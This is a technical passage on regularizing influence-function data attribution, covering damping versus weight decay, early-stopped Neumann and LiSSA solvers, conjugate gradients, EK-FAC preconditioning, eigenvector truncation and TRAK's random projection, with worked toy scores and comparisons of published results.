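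C shows the effect of damping an indefinite matrix. Its curvature is −0.01, so adding a small λ brings the denominator closer to zero and increases the magnitude of the score. At λ = 0.005 the filter factor is 2, so it is no longer a fraction. The score is −2 at λ = 0.009 and +2 at λ = 0.011. Ma and Nyarko describe the general trade-off as bias at large λ against instability at small λ. When some eigenvalues are negative, the most dangerous values of λ are those close to the magnitude of a negative eigenvalue, and a large network may have many such eigenvalues.

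### The sign of a score along negative curvature

C's score is negative under the exact inverse and Tikhonov's method, but positive under strong damping and when replacing the eigenvalues with their absolute values. The negative and positive scores measure different quantities.

The negative sign corresponds to a step towards the maximum of the quadratic model. Gradient descent moves away from that maximum, so the sign is no reason to expect retraining without C to lower f.

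The positive sign matches the first steps of further training without C, so an experimenter could check it. It does not show where the parameters would end up, and retraining the network from scratch might put them on either side of the current weights.

The size of the positive score has even less meaning. It is 2 at λ = 0.011, 0.2 at λ = 0.02 and 0.02 at λ = 0.11, so λ determines it almost entirely. Using absolute eigenvalues gives a single value, 0.2, but only by assuming that the loss curves upward as sharply as it actually curves downward. An analyst could defend a positive sign for C as a claim about short further training, but none of the four methods can establish how much C matters.

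Wang and colleagues replace H with G throughout their work. This avoids the sign problem only by discarding the information that the direction curves downward.

### Source conditions and saturation

Inverse-problems theory can bound the bias, but only for solutions that meet a source condition. Clason's lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) show that without some such assumption, a regularized solution can approach the true one arbitrarily slowly as the noise vanishes.

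For Lavrentiev's method, the source condition requires the true parameter shift to have the form δ = Hˢw, for some exponent s > 0 and vector w of moderate length. Along each eigenvector, δₖ = σₖˢwₖ, so the shift must be small wherever the curvature is small. The gradient's component is Nσₖδₖ, so it must fall at least as fast as σₖ¹⁺ˢ. Clason accordingly describes a source condition as a strengthened Picard condition.

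If the condition holds with s between 0 and 1, the bias in δ is at most λˢ‖w‖. The amplified noise is at most η/λ, where η bounds the error in the right-hand side. Choosing λ to balance these two bounds gives a total error of order η^(s/(s+1)), which is η^½ when s = 1.

Even for a smoother solution, the bias shrinks no faster than in proportion to λ, a limit mathematicians call saturation. The filter factor implies that damping removes a fraction of about λ/σ along a direction with σ far above λ, so halving λ only halves the bias, however well the data determine that direction. Plato (2016), in *Converse results, saturation and quasi-optimality for Lavrentiev regularization of accretive problems*, proves that only a solution of zero can beat this rate.

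Tikhonov's method removes a fraction of about μ/σ² instead, and saturates later. Under a stricter source condition (s = 2), its error is of order η^⅔. Reducing the error tenfold under this condition requires data about 32 times more accurate with Tikhonov's method and a hundred times more accurate with Lavrentiev's. Tikhonov's method has the same advantage on sharply curved directions in the toy scores, where A's bias is 0.047 with λ = 0.01 but 0.005 with the comparable μ = 0.0001. Clason shows that truncation, which keeps those directions exactly, never saturates.

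The bias formula is exact and the noise bound holds for any matrix without negative eigenvalues, including G, so both apply directly to attribution. Plato also proves that the length of the bias vector can only grow with λ. However, that result concerns the parameter shift. A score sums terms of both signs, so biases in different directions can partly cancel.

The saturation theorems do not all apply to a network, because it has finitely many parameters. The Tikhonov theorem assumes a kind of ill-posedness that occurs only in infinitely many dimensions, as Hofmann and Plato point out. Plato's theorem for Lavrentiev's method does cover a singular matrix, because noise in a flat direction still grows as 1/λ. For an invertible matrix, the best achievable error is proportional to η once η is small enough, but the constant can be as large as 1/σ, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue. That bound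 would be 1,000 if the toy Hessian had only its three positive eigenvalues, so the guarantee is of little use at realistic noise levels.

None of Plato's theorems applies to an indefinite H. *Lavrentiev's regularization method in Hilbert spaces revisited* (2015) extends the method to nonlinear equations, but only for monotone operators. The map from parameters to training gradients is monotone exactly when the loss is convex in the parameters, so the extension does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

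Nobody seems to have checked the assumption that the gradients of single training examples satisfy the source condition. In finite dimensions some w always exists, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the length of w. For scores, with s = 1, the bias is at most λ times the sum of the terms |c|/σ². At λ = 0.02, this bound is 0.10 for A, which satisfies the Picard condition, and the actual bias is 0.085. For B, which doesn't satisfy it, the bound is 60 and the actual bias is 2.9, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

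The Fisher calculation suggests that real gradients resemble B, because it gives a shift whose components grow as 1/√σ, which no positive s fits. For a query that resembles the training data, flat directions then contribute as much to the score as sharp ones. Under the power law for G, every tenfold cut in λ lets in about eleven times as many directions, so the score may not converge as λ decreases.

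Plato's converse theorems suggest a rough test. By these theorems, if the bias shrinks in proportion to λ, the solution must satisfy the source condition with s = 1. For a finite matrix, the bias always shrinks this way once λ is small enough, but an analyst can check whether it does so at the values of λ in use. When λ is lowered from 0.02 to 0.01 and then to 0.005, A's score changes by 0.039 and then 0.022, while B's changes by 0.15 and then 0.24. B's growing changes suggest that much of its score still lies in directions that damping suppresses. A's shrinking changes are weaker evidence that little of its score does, because directions with curvature far below the smallest λ tested would barely affect these changes.

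Even with a source condition, the theory describes the limit where errors in the right-hand side vanish, but most of the error in attribution is in the curvature matrix and the quadratic model.

### Damping and weight decay

Damping differs from weight decay, though it is sometimes described as L2 regularization. Weight decay adds a penalty ½ω‖θ‖² to the loss during training, which pulls the weights towards zero. Damping is applied after training, and Wei and colleagues write its penalty as ½λ‖Δθ‖², where Δθ is the change from the trained weights. Their reasons for damping are that it keeps the step small enough for the quadratic model to be accurate and stops the solution from diverging.

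Damping and weight decay also differ in a Bayesian reading. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses a probability distribution over parameters, with a quadratic term that concentrates it around the trained model. To leading order, the resulting scores equal damped influence scores, where λ is the strength of the quadratic term. Weight decay instead corresponds to a distribution centred on zero.

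The damped influence formula has the same form as the influence function of a model trained with weight decay when λ = ω, but H, g and q differ because they depend on the trained weights, which weight decay changes. The forms match because the Hessian of the penalized loss is H + ωI, so the influence function of the model trained with weight decay contains (H + ωI)⁻¹.

The one-parameter model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how much difference this makes. Its curvature is 1. The table compares the estimated effect of removing the 6 with how far the minimum actually moves when the penalty is held fixed.

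| Model | Trained value | Estimated move | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no damping | 3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| No penalty, damping λ = 1 | 3 | −0.375 | −1 |
| Weight decay ω = 1, no damping | 1.5 | −0.56 | −0.64 |

Damping halves the estimate but doesn't change the model or the true answer, so the difference is bias. Weight decay changes the model, the slope of the deleted example's loss (now −4.5 instead of −3) and the true answer. The estimate for that model has no regularization bias, only the usual first-order error. Damping and weight decay aren't equivalent even here, where the loss is exactly quadratic and there are none of the complications of deep networks. The damped estimate of −0.375 is defensible only as an answer to a different counterfactual, in which a penalty holds the parameter near 3.

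If training reached the minimum of a loss with weight decay ω, and H contains only the data part of that loss, then ωI is needed to complete the Hessian, and adding it introduces no bias. Any further damping λ does introduce bias, with filter factor (σ + ω)/(σ + ω + λ). If the software already includes the penalty in H, adding ωI would count it twice.

Training with weight decay ω can make scores more stable without biasing them, since it raises every eigenvalue of the data loss's Hessian by ω. A convex model trained this way may need no damping. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) assumed a strictly convex loss and used a damping coefficient of 0.0 for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. In a deep network, weight decay can seldom replace damping entirely. An ω of 0.0001 would not offset a curvature of −0.01, and training with weight decay may lead to weights where the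 curvature is quite different.

Common optimizers further weaken the equivalence between damping and weight decay. Adam with decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the decay isn't rescaled along with the gradient. At a stationary point, the Hessian should therefore include a decay term of roughly ω times a diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. Adding ωI instead would overstate the decay for some weights and understate it for others.

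## Stopping an iterative solver early

The iterative solvers that compute inverse Hessian-vector products for large networks stop after J steps, before reaching the exact answer. Stopping early suppresses much the same low-curvature directions as damping does, so J and the step size α are regularization settings even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

### The Neumann series

The simplest solver generalizes the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for any number a between 0 and 2. Putting the matrix α(H + λI) in place of a gives the Neumann series:

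(H + λI)⁻¹q = α Σⱼ (I − α(H + λI))ʲ q, for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The solver adds up the terms without forming any matrix power. It starts from x₀ = 0 and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α[(H + λI)xₖ − q]

The bracket is the gradient of the quadratic ½xᵀ(H + λI)x − xᵀq, so the series is gradient descent on this quadratic. If the quadratic has a minimum, its minimizer is the damped inverse Hessian-vector product.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − α(σ + λ). The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2/(σ + λ) for the largest σ. Wang and colleagues set the limit at half that value, which also stops the error from changing sign at each step. In the toy Hessian, whose largest curvature is 10, their limit is 0.1 when λ = 0. With α = 0.05, the error along the sharpest direction halves at every step. Along the direction with curvature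 0.001, it shrinks by only 0.005% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall by 90%.

Multiplying a vector by the full Hessian requires a pass over all N training examples. LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) avoids this by estimating the Hessian from a fresh random minibatch at each step. Koh and Liang averaged ten LiSSA runs of 5,000 steps each, using one example per step. For their logistic regression on 55,000 digit images, this gave accurate scores from 50,000 random draws, fewer than the number of training examples. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

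Engineers have also used the Neumann series to train networks. In preliminary experiments for *Neumann Optimizer* (2017), the extra computation for Hessian-vector products outweighed the benefit of better training steps. More computation can be justified for attribution, because one solve per query serves every training example and the accuracy of that solve directly affects the scores.

### The damping implied by J steps

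After J steps, the solver has multiplied the component of q along an eigenvector by the first J terms of a geometric series with ratio 1 − α(σ + λ). Their sum is

[1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ)

The numerator is the fraction of the damped inverse that the solver has recovered so far. When λ = 0, it is the filter factor.

When the solver takes many small steps, the power in the numerator is close to e^(−αJ(σ + λ)). The whole expression then approaches the damped inverse, 1/(σ + λ), if αJ(σ + λ) is large, and αJ if it is small. A solver that ran to convergence with damping λ + 1/(αJ) would have the same two limits, so Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping after J steps adds damping of about 1/(αJ). Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues had already related the truncated series to a damped inverse in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022). They studied problems in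 which one optimization contains another, such as tuning the settings of a training run, where the inner Hessian is often singular.

The approximation is fairly close when no curvature is negative. With λ = 0 and many steps, stopping early keeps more of each direction than the matching damping, by at most 30%. It also separates sharp from flat directions more cleanly, since its filter factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the curvature falls by a factor of 22, compared with 81 for damping.

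The table gives the toy scores for α = 0.05 and λ = 0, followed by the scores under the matching damping.

| Steps J | 1/(αJ) | A, stopped | B, stopped | C, stopped | A, damped | B, damped | C, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.445 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 29 | 1.49 | 1.30 | −0.25 |
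| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 1.50 | 3.28 | about 10²¹ | 1.50 | 2.80 | −0.20 |

B overtakes A after about 10,200 steps, so the ranking of these two examples depends on when the solver stops. Reporting λ alone isn't enough to determine the scores, because with λ = 0.02, B's score is 0.41 if the solver converges but 0.36 if it stops after 1,000 steps.

### Landweber iteration

Inverse-problems researchers have long used early stopping as a regularizer. Their basic method is Landweber iteration, which solves Kx = y by gradient descent on ½‖Kx − y‖²:

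xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αKᵀ(y − Kxₖ)

Since the Gauss-Newton matrix G equals KᵀK, this is the Neumann update for G with λ = 0 and with Kᵀy in place of q. The match is exact if q has no component along directions where G has zero curvature. A query gradient may have such components, and each step then adds α times them to the result, so it never converges. This doesn't affect the attribution scores if the training gradients have no component along those directions, as is true for squared error and cross-entropy when the gradients and G come from the same data.

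The number of steps plays the role of 1/λ. Taking more steps reduces the bias but lets the solver amplify an error in the gradient by a factor of up to αJ. The total error can therefore fall and then rise, which is called semiconvergence.

Unlike damping, Landweber iteration doesn't saturate. The fraction it misses along a well-determined direction is about e^(−αJσ), so doubling the number of steps J squares this fraction. After 1,000 steps, A's bias is 0.003, compared with 0.085 for damping with λ = 0.02.

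Landweber iteration applied to H itself has the update xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αH(q − Hxₖ) and the filter factor 1 − (1 − ασ²)ᴶ. It uses squared curvature where the Neumann series uses curvature, just as Tikhonov's method does where Lavrentiev's uses curvature. It therefore converges even on an indefinite Hessian, and C's score approaches its exact value of −0.2. But squaring the curvature also makes the conditioning much worse. In the toy Hessian, α must be below 0.02. With α = 0.01, recovering 63% of the direction with curvature 0.001 takes 100 million steps, compared with 20,000 for the Neumann series at α = 0.05.

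*Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks* (2023) uses another series that works with negative curvature. The series converges to the inverse of the Hessian with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value, which would give C a score of +0.2. It also recovers the sharply curved directions first.

### Divergence along negative curvature

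Along C's direction of negative curvature, each step of the Neumann series multiplies the error by 1.0005. The error grows by a factor of only 1.65 after 1,000 steps, but by a factor of 148 after 10,000. The rule that stopping after J steps acts like adding damping of 1/(αJ) fails here. At 10,000 steps, the series gives C a score of +29, while the matching damping gives −0.25.

The stopped score can still be interpreted, because gradient descent on the quadratic approximates further training. Vicol and colleagues credit Lorraine and colleagues (2020) with proving that the first K terms of the series correspond to differentiating through K steps of gradient descent starting at the optimum. C's score of 0.13 is therefore the predicted effect of 1,000 further full-batch steps without C at a learning rate of 0.05, provided the quadratic stays accurate that far. The score's size is definite only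 for a stated J and α, but strong damping couldn't give it a definite size at all. The score of 29 corresponds to a much longer move, over which the quadratic is less likely to hold.

Ma and Nyarko run this kind of training directly. Starting from the trained model, they take a few hundred gradient steps with the weight of one training example increased, do the same with it decreased, and compare the two models' outputs. On a small digit classifier, LDS rose sharply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off near 0.49. At their preferred step size of 0.03, 200 steps correspond to an implied damping of about 0.17. With the largest step size, accuracy later declined slightly, which they attribute to instability or to leaving the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only about 0.02, so a plateau in LDS is little evidence of how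 accurate the predictions for single examples are.

Stopping a solver before the error has grown can also hide negative curvature. Fisher and colleagues found that the quadratic had no minimum for two language models, BART-base and DistilGPT-2. They then chose the smallest λ for which the quadratic stayed bounded during the solver's run, and took this as evidence that H + λI had no negative eigenvalues. The toy example suggests that this test is weak, since 65% growth over 1,000 steps could easily go unnoticed.

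### Choosing LiSSA's step size and batch size

LiSSA has a reputation for being expensive and hard to tune. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, replace the tuning with three formulas for the case where the curvature matrix is G. They need only its largest eigenvalue σ_max and its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues:

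- step size α = 1/(σ_max + λ)
- batch size of at least C × trace/σ_max, where C is a constant somewhat above 1
- number of steps J proportional to 1/(αλ)

The batch-size rule, the least familiar of these, is needed because the curvature on a minibatch can be much higher than the average curvature, which is all that standard advice considers. Suppose a model has 100 perpendicular directions with an average curvature of 1 each, and each training example has a curvature of 100 along one direction and zero along the rest. With α = 0.5 and one example per step, the error along a given direction stays the same in 99% of steps and is multiplied by −49 in the other 1%. The average error halves at each step, but the mean squared error grows 25-fold. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is 100, and with batches of 100 examples the mean squared error roughly halves at each step.

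Klochkov and Liu prove that the same thing can happen in a simple classification task, where LiSSA converges on average while its mean squared error goes to infinity. An analyst therefore can't rely on LiSSA's estimate just because it is right on average. Even when the batch is large enough to keep the error bounded, some sampling error remains. More steps don't remove it, but a larger batch reduces it.

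The paper estimates σ_max by multiplying G by random vectors and computing the largest eigenvalue of the resulting small matrix. The next table gives its results and recommended settings for λ = 5 and C = 2. The paper lists a batch size of 5 for ResNet-50, but its own figures give about 87.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
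| ResNet-50 | 470 | 0.002 | 87 images | 200 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

For language models, batch size is measured in tokens, so one ordinary text sequence is a large enough batch. The paper's code runs LiSSA for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine with four A100 GPUs.

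One experiment on ResNet-18 compared batches of 10, 100 and 200 images over 1,000 steps. The scores settled more slowly with batches of 10, even after averaging ten runs to equalize the amount of data. Another experiment compared LiSSA's scores for both ResNets with the results of fine-tuning under a penalty for moving away from the trained model. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both were close to zero. In a third group both were large but disagreed, perhaps because fine-tuning had moved the model beyond the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

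These settings keep the computation manageable because λ is large. The trace of G implies that at most about 3,000 of ResNet-18's 11 million directions can have a curvature above 5, so damping cuts nearly all the others by more than half. The number of steps grows as 1/λ, so λ = 0.005 for Mistral would take about two million steps. Setting J = 2/(αλ) also leaves an implied damping of λ/2, so the solver recovers only about 86% of the damped inverse in the flattest directions.

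Some reported divergence may be due to a poor step size. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) applied LiSSA to matrices built from random vectors and found that it converged only in limited circumstances, such as when there were many samples. Its LiSSA recursion has no step size, which is equivalent to setting α = 1, so it converges only if every eigenvalue is below 2. For large random matrices of this kind, that requires about six times as many samples as dimensions.

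Zhou and colleagues recommend Schulz's method, which improves an estimate X of the inverse of a matrix M by replacing it with X + X(I − MX). Each step squares the error matrix I − MX. If X starts at αI, t steps therefore give the same result as 2ᵗ terms of the Neumann series, so 20 steps match about a million terms. Stopping early still regularizes, with the same filter as the truncated series, but the method reaches a given implied damping in far fewer steps. Because the method has to store and multiply whole matrices, Zhou and colleagues apply it to small approximations of the curvature in models fine-tuned through low-rank weight updates.

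### Starting from the gradient

Public implementations often start LiSSA from q instead of zero. This is harmless in Koh and Liang's version, which multiplies by the step size only at the end, because q is the first term of the series. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode for LiSSA includes the step size α in every update but still starts from q. In each eigendirection, the result therefore contains an extra term equal to the component of q times (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ.

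This extra term is the part of the starting point that the solver hasn't yet corrected. It shrinks quickly along sharp directions but slowly along flat ones, where it has the same effect as 1/α additional steps. In the toy example, this means 20 more steps, which raise B's score after 1,000 steps from 0.445 to 0.448. With the recommended settings for Mistral, it would mean 5,000 more steps on top of the 2,000 run. Along the flattest directions, the solver would then return about 154% of the damped inverse instead of 86%.

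If the solver starts from q, the scores before its first step are the dot products qᵀg, which ignore curvature. A solver that starts from zero produces the same ranking after its first step.

### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients minimizes the same quadratic in far fewer steps. After k steps, it has found the lowest point among all linear combinations of q, Hq, …, Hᵏ⁻¹q. A k-step Neumann series is one such combination, with weights that depend only on α and λ. In conjugate gradients, the weights also depend on q, so the filter factors depend on q as well as on the curvature.

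This dependence can be strong, as in the earlier two-parameter model with curvatures of 2 and 0.01. The first step of conjugate gradients multiplies q by qᵀq/qᵀHq. For q = (1, 0.1), the multiplier is 0.505 and the filter factors are 1.01 and 0.005. For q = (0.1, 1), the multiplier is 33.7 and the filter factors are 67 and 0.34. The second solution greatly overshoots along the sharp direction because progress along the flat direction lowers the quadratic more than the overshoot raises it.

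As a result, the score can depend on which gradient we solve for. Let the query gradient be (1, 0.1) and the training gradient (0.1, 1), with an exact score of 10.05. After one step of conjugate gradients, solving for the query gradient gives 0.10, while solving for the training gradient gives 6.7. A second step would give the exact score either way. A Neumann series gives the same score for both choices at any step because it applies one fixed matrix. When conjugate gradients is used to solve for the query gradient, scores for the same query share a filter and remain comparable, but scores for different queries reflect different amounts of regularization.

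Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients where they wanted an exact solution, assuming H has only positive eigenvalues. Each step length is a ratio with pᵀHp in the denominator, where p is the current search direction. If pᵀHp is negative, the quadratic falls without limit along p, so a careful implementation stops or adds damping. A solver that continues moves to the maximum along p. If C's gradient lay entirely along the eigenvector with curvature −0.01, that solver would return the exact score of −0.2 after one step. Checking the sign of pᵀHp detects negative curvature directly, while the Neumann series reveals it only after its error has visibly grown.

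Fisher and colleagues compare how much computation iterative solvers need for convex models. The number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number for conjugate gradients, and with the condition number itself for stochastic gradient descent. A condition number of 10,000 therefore contributes a factor of 100 for conjugate gradients and 10,000 for stochastic gradient descent. But each step of conjugate gradients uses the full dataset. When they include the error from having a finite sample, they find that a variance-reduced stochastic solver has the better bound. Their bounds require an invertible Hessian, so they don't cover most deep networks.

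Using minibatches in conjugate gradients would save computation but undermine the method. Each new search direction must be compatible with the previous ones under the same matrix, so that later steps don't undo earlier progress. Using a different minibatch at each step breaks this compatibility and makes the step lengths unreliable. Using one minibatch throughout keeps the method stable, but solves the problem only for that minibatch's curvature. This is the main reason Wang and colleagues build on the Neumann series instead.

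### Preconditioning with EK-FAC

The Neumann series is slow because the sharpest direction limits the step size for all the others. Wang and colleagues address this with ASTRA, which rescales each step using EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation to G. Writing P for the EK-FAC matrix, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)xₖ − q]

with a minibatch estimate in place of G. If P were equal to G, the error would shrink by the same factor, 1 − α, along every eigenvector. Where EK-FAC overstates the damped curvature tenfold, the factor is 1 − α/10. Stopping early then mainly affects directions whose curvature EK-FAC overestimates, instead of all flat directions.

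When the iteration starts from zero with α = 1, its first step gives the usual EK-FAC influence scores. ASTRA starts from this solution, so further steps correct EK-FAC's errors. For plain LiSSA and ASTRA, the experimenters tried step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001 and kept the best. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Its step size was 0.01 on all four tasks in this comparison, while the best step size for LiSSA varied a hundredfold. The last column shows how long LiSSA would take to bring its implied damping down to λ.

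| Dataset | λ | Best LiSSA step size | Steps until 1/(αJ) = λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.0052 | 1 | 190 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0052 | 0.1 | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 7,100 |
| Concrete strength | 0.0017 | 0.1 | 5,900 |

The main comparison covered small fully connected networks on regression and image tasks, a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each task, the experimenters retrained on 100 random halves of the data, with 10 to 100 seeds per half, and measured LDS over about 100 queries. ASTRA influence scores reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings with one model, and often 0.6 with an ensemble. On the ResNet-9, the ensemble reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence, which relies on extra assumptions in convolutional layers.

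Both methods used the same λ, taken from SOURCE, a technique that differentiates through segments of the training run. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a more accurate inverse at that damping, but EK-FAC might have done better with a λ tuned to it. On FashionMNIST, the more accurate inverse helped much more after ensembling, so seed noise was probably the main limit on the single-model scores.

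Solver error may also explain some of LiSSA's poor results in published comparisons, where it sometimes does worse than plain gradient dot products. The damping implied by stopping early would alone only push LiSSA's scores towards those dot products, so the worse results suggest instability or sampling noise as well.

### How much low-curvature directions contribute

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the directions that early stopping suppresses matter for predicting retraining. They trained fully connected networks on 6,144 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST and reduced λ to 0.0001, about one-fiftieth of its value in the main comparison, so that damping would not hide the flat directions.

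They sorted the eigenvectors of the EK-FAC matrix into five nested groups because computing the eigenvectors of G was infeasible. The first group contained directions with curvature above 0.1, the second those above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. As LiSSA and ASTRA ran on an arbitrarily chosen query, they repeatedly projected the current solution onto each group, computed influence scores from that projection alone, and measured the scores' LDS. They also tracked the value of the quadratic within each group. They averaged the curves over ten seeds.

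With LiSSA, the quadratic objective levelled off first in the groups that contained only sharp directions. LDS kept rising after that, as the solver made progress along flatter directions. Scores that used only sharp directions had a clearly lower LDS than scores that included flatter ones, and the gap widened during the run. ASTRA showed the same pattern but with much less delay along flat directions. Bringing LiSSA's implied damping down to 0.0001 would have taken 100,000 steps on MNIST, where its step size was 0.1, and a million on FashionMNIST, where it was 0.01.

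This is direct evidence that flat directions carry signal about retraining as well as noise, which the failure of the Picard condition had only suggested. If they contained mostly noise, adding them should have lowered LDS. However, the experiment did not fully test the flattest directions, because damping still shrank every direction with curvature below 0.0001 by at least half, and no group included directions below 0.00001. It also relied on EK-FAC's curvature estimates to sort the directions. The result doesn't mean that less damping is always better, since other experiments have found higher LDS with more damping.

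Klochkov and Liu speculate that sharp directions in a language model encode general features of language, such as sentence structure, while flat ones encode specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared the gradients of all twenty in OPT. Including the damped inverse lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences more than between a sentence and its paraphrase. The evidence is thin because they used only twenty sentences and did no retraining. Their reported step size of 0.003 also exceeds the convergence limit of about 0.0025 implied by their estimate of OPT's largest eigenvalue.

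## Truncation, gradient projection and Kronecker-factored curvature

Truncation removes the contribution of low-curvature directions to an influence score, whereas damping and early stopping only shrink it. Truncation inverts the curvature only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a chosen threshold, so the filter factor is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Large networks have too many eigenvectors to compute, so engineers keep a few leading ones, project the gradients onto random directions, or build each layer's curvature matrix from small Kronecker factors. They do this mainly to save memory and time, but each method also regularizes the scores.

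The table applies several thresholds to the absolute eigenvalues of the toy Hessian, whose curvatures are 10, 0.1, 0.001 and −0.01.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 1.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Threshold 0.0005 | 1.50 | 3.30 | −0.20 |
| Damping, λ = 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

With a truncation threshold of 0.05, A's score stays exactly the same because truncation doesn't change the contributions from sharp directions, whereas damping slightly reduces them. B loses the 3 points that came from its flattest direction. C's score becomes zero, the same as that of an example with no effect.

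Damped scores change gradually with λ, but truncated scores jump when the threshold crosses an eigenvalue. B's score goes from 0.3 to 3.3 as the threshold passes 0.001, and a small error in an eigenvalue near the threshold can cause the same jump. This isn't a problem if the threshold falls in a gap in the spectrum. Here, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 gives the same three scores. The language-model spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured has no gap, so any threshold for such a model is somewhat arbitrary.

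The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse is truncation with a threshold of zero. Among all parameter shifts that come closest to solving Hδ = g/N, it gives the shortest. In practice the threshold has to be positive, since rounding turns zero eigenvalues into tiny nonzero ones. Skipping only the zero eigenvalues also isn't enough. Bui and colleagues' unlearning update did this and reduced a classifier to guessing.

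### Keeping the leading eigenvectors

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) uses Arnoldi iteration, which for a symmetric matrix is closely related to the Lanczos method, to find the directions of sharpest curvature. The method runs up to 200 steps from a random starting vector, keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, often 10 to 100, and sums the score over those directions.

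The eigenvectors need computing only once per model. Each example then needs one number per retained direction, which the software can compute without storing the whole gradient. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, scoring was about ten thousand times faster than with LiSSA. Because the starting vector is random, every query also gets the same filter, unlike with conjugate gradients.

However, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the exact score gives the retained directions the least weight, because the largest eigenvalues of H correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse. Schioppa and colleagues give two reasons for keeping these directions. One is that dropping directions with curvature below σ changes the value of the quadratic model by at most ½σ‖δ‖², where δ is the parameter shift. But this bound can be large, because shifts along flat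 directions are long. In the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures 2 and 0.01 and gradient (1, 0.1), the shift is 0.5 along the sharp direction and 10 along the flat one (taking N = 1). The bound is then 0.5, twice the amount by which the shift along the sharp direction lowers the quadratic.

Their other, stronger reason is that if the estimate of H contains random noise of the same size in every direction, the variance of the solution along an eigenvector grows as 1/σ². Truncation removes the noisiest part of the solution, along with any signal there. Schioppa and colleagues also tried keeping the leading eigenvectors of the inverse instead, which did worse. That result fits the noise argument, but a few directions chosen from a vast flat region would probably predict little even without noise.

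Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g, in most of their tests. This is an example's score for itself. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence, so a good method should rank them first. On a 3,000-parameter network trained on digits with a fifth of the labels randomized, truncated scores with enough directions found the mislabelled images better than scores from the exact Hessian. They attribute this to near-zero eigenvalues in the exact Hessian.

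The benefit of using curvature varied by task. The baseline was random projection of the gradients, which ignores curvature, and the measure was average precision, which is 100 when all mislabelled examples rank above the rest. On the larger digit classifier, truncation to 100 directions scored 92.9 and random projection 93.9. For a translation model with shuffled sentence pairs, truncation to 20 directions scored 54.4 and random projection 28.0. The truncated scores also helped to clean a web corpus of 100 million sentence pairs. A model trained on the tenth with the lowest self-influence reached a translation score (BLEU) of 30.8, compared with 28.6 when random projection selected the tenth and 17.8 for the full corpus.

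They handled negative curvature separately. After fine-tuning an image model with 300 million parameters, they found that negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total size of the 100 largest eigenvalues, so they kept only the positive ones. An example like C would score zero under that rule at any threshold.

Finding mislabelled data is a much easier test than predicting retraining. By the earlier Fisher calculation, every direction with nonzero curvature adds about 1 to an average example's exact self-influence. The Gauss-Newton matrix G of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 can have up to 500,000 such directions, so 100 of them could contribute as little as 0.02% of the total self-influence. Park and colleagues measured a much lower LDS for an Arnoldi-based method than for their own. In Wang and colleagues' subspace experiment, scores limited to sharp directions also predicted retraining less well.

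### Random projection in TRAK

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, avoids eigenvectors entirely. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. These gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, p, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix to get a vector φ of length m, far shorter than p. The score of training example i for query z is

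φ(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over several models trained on random subsets of the data. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Park and colleagues choose that amount by maximizing LDS on the models they have already trained.

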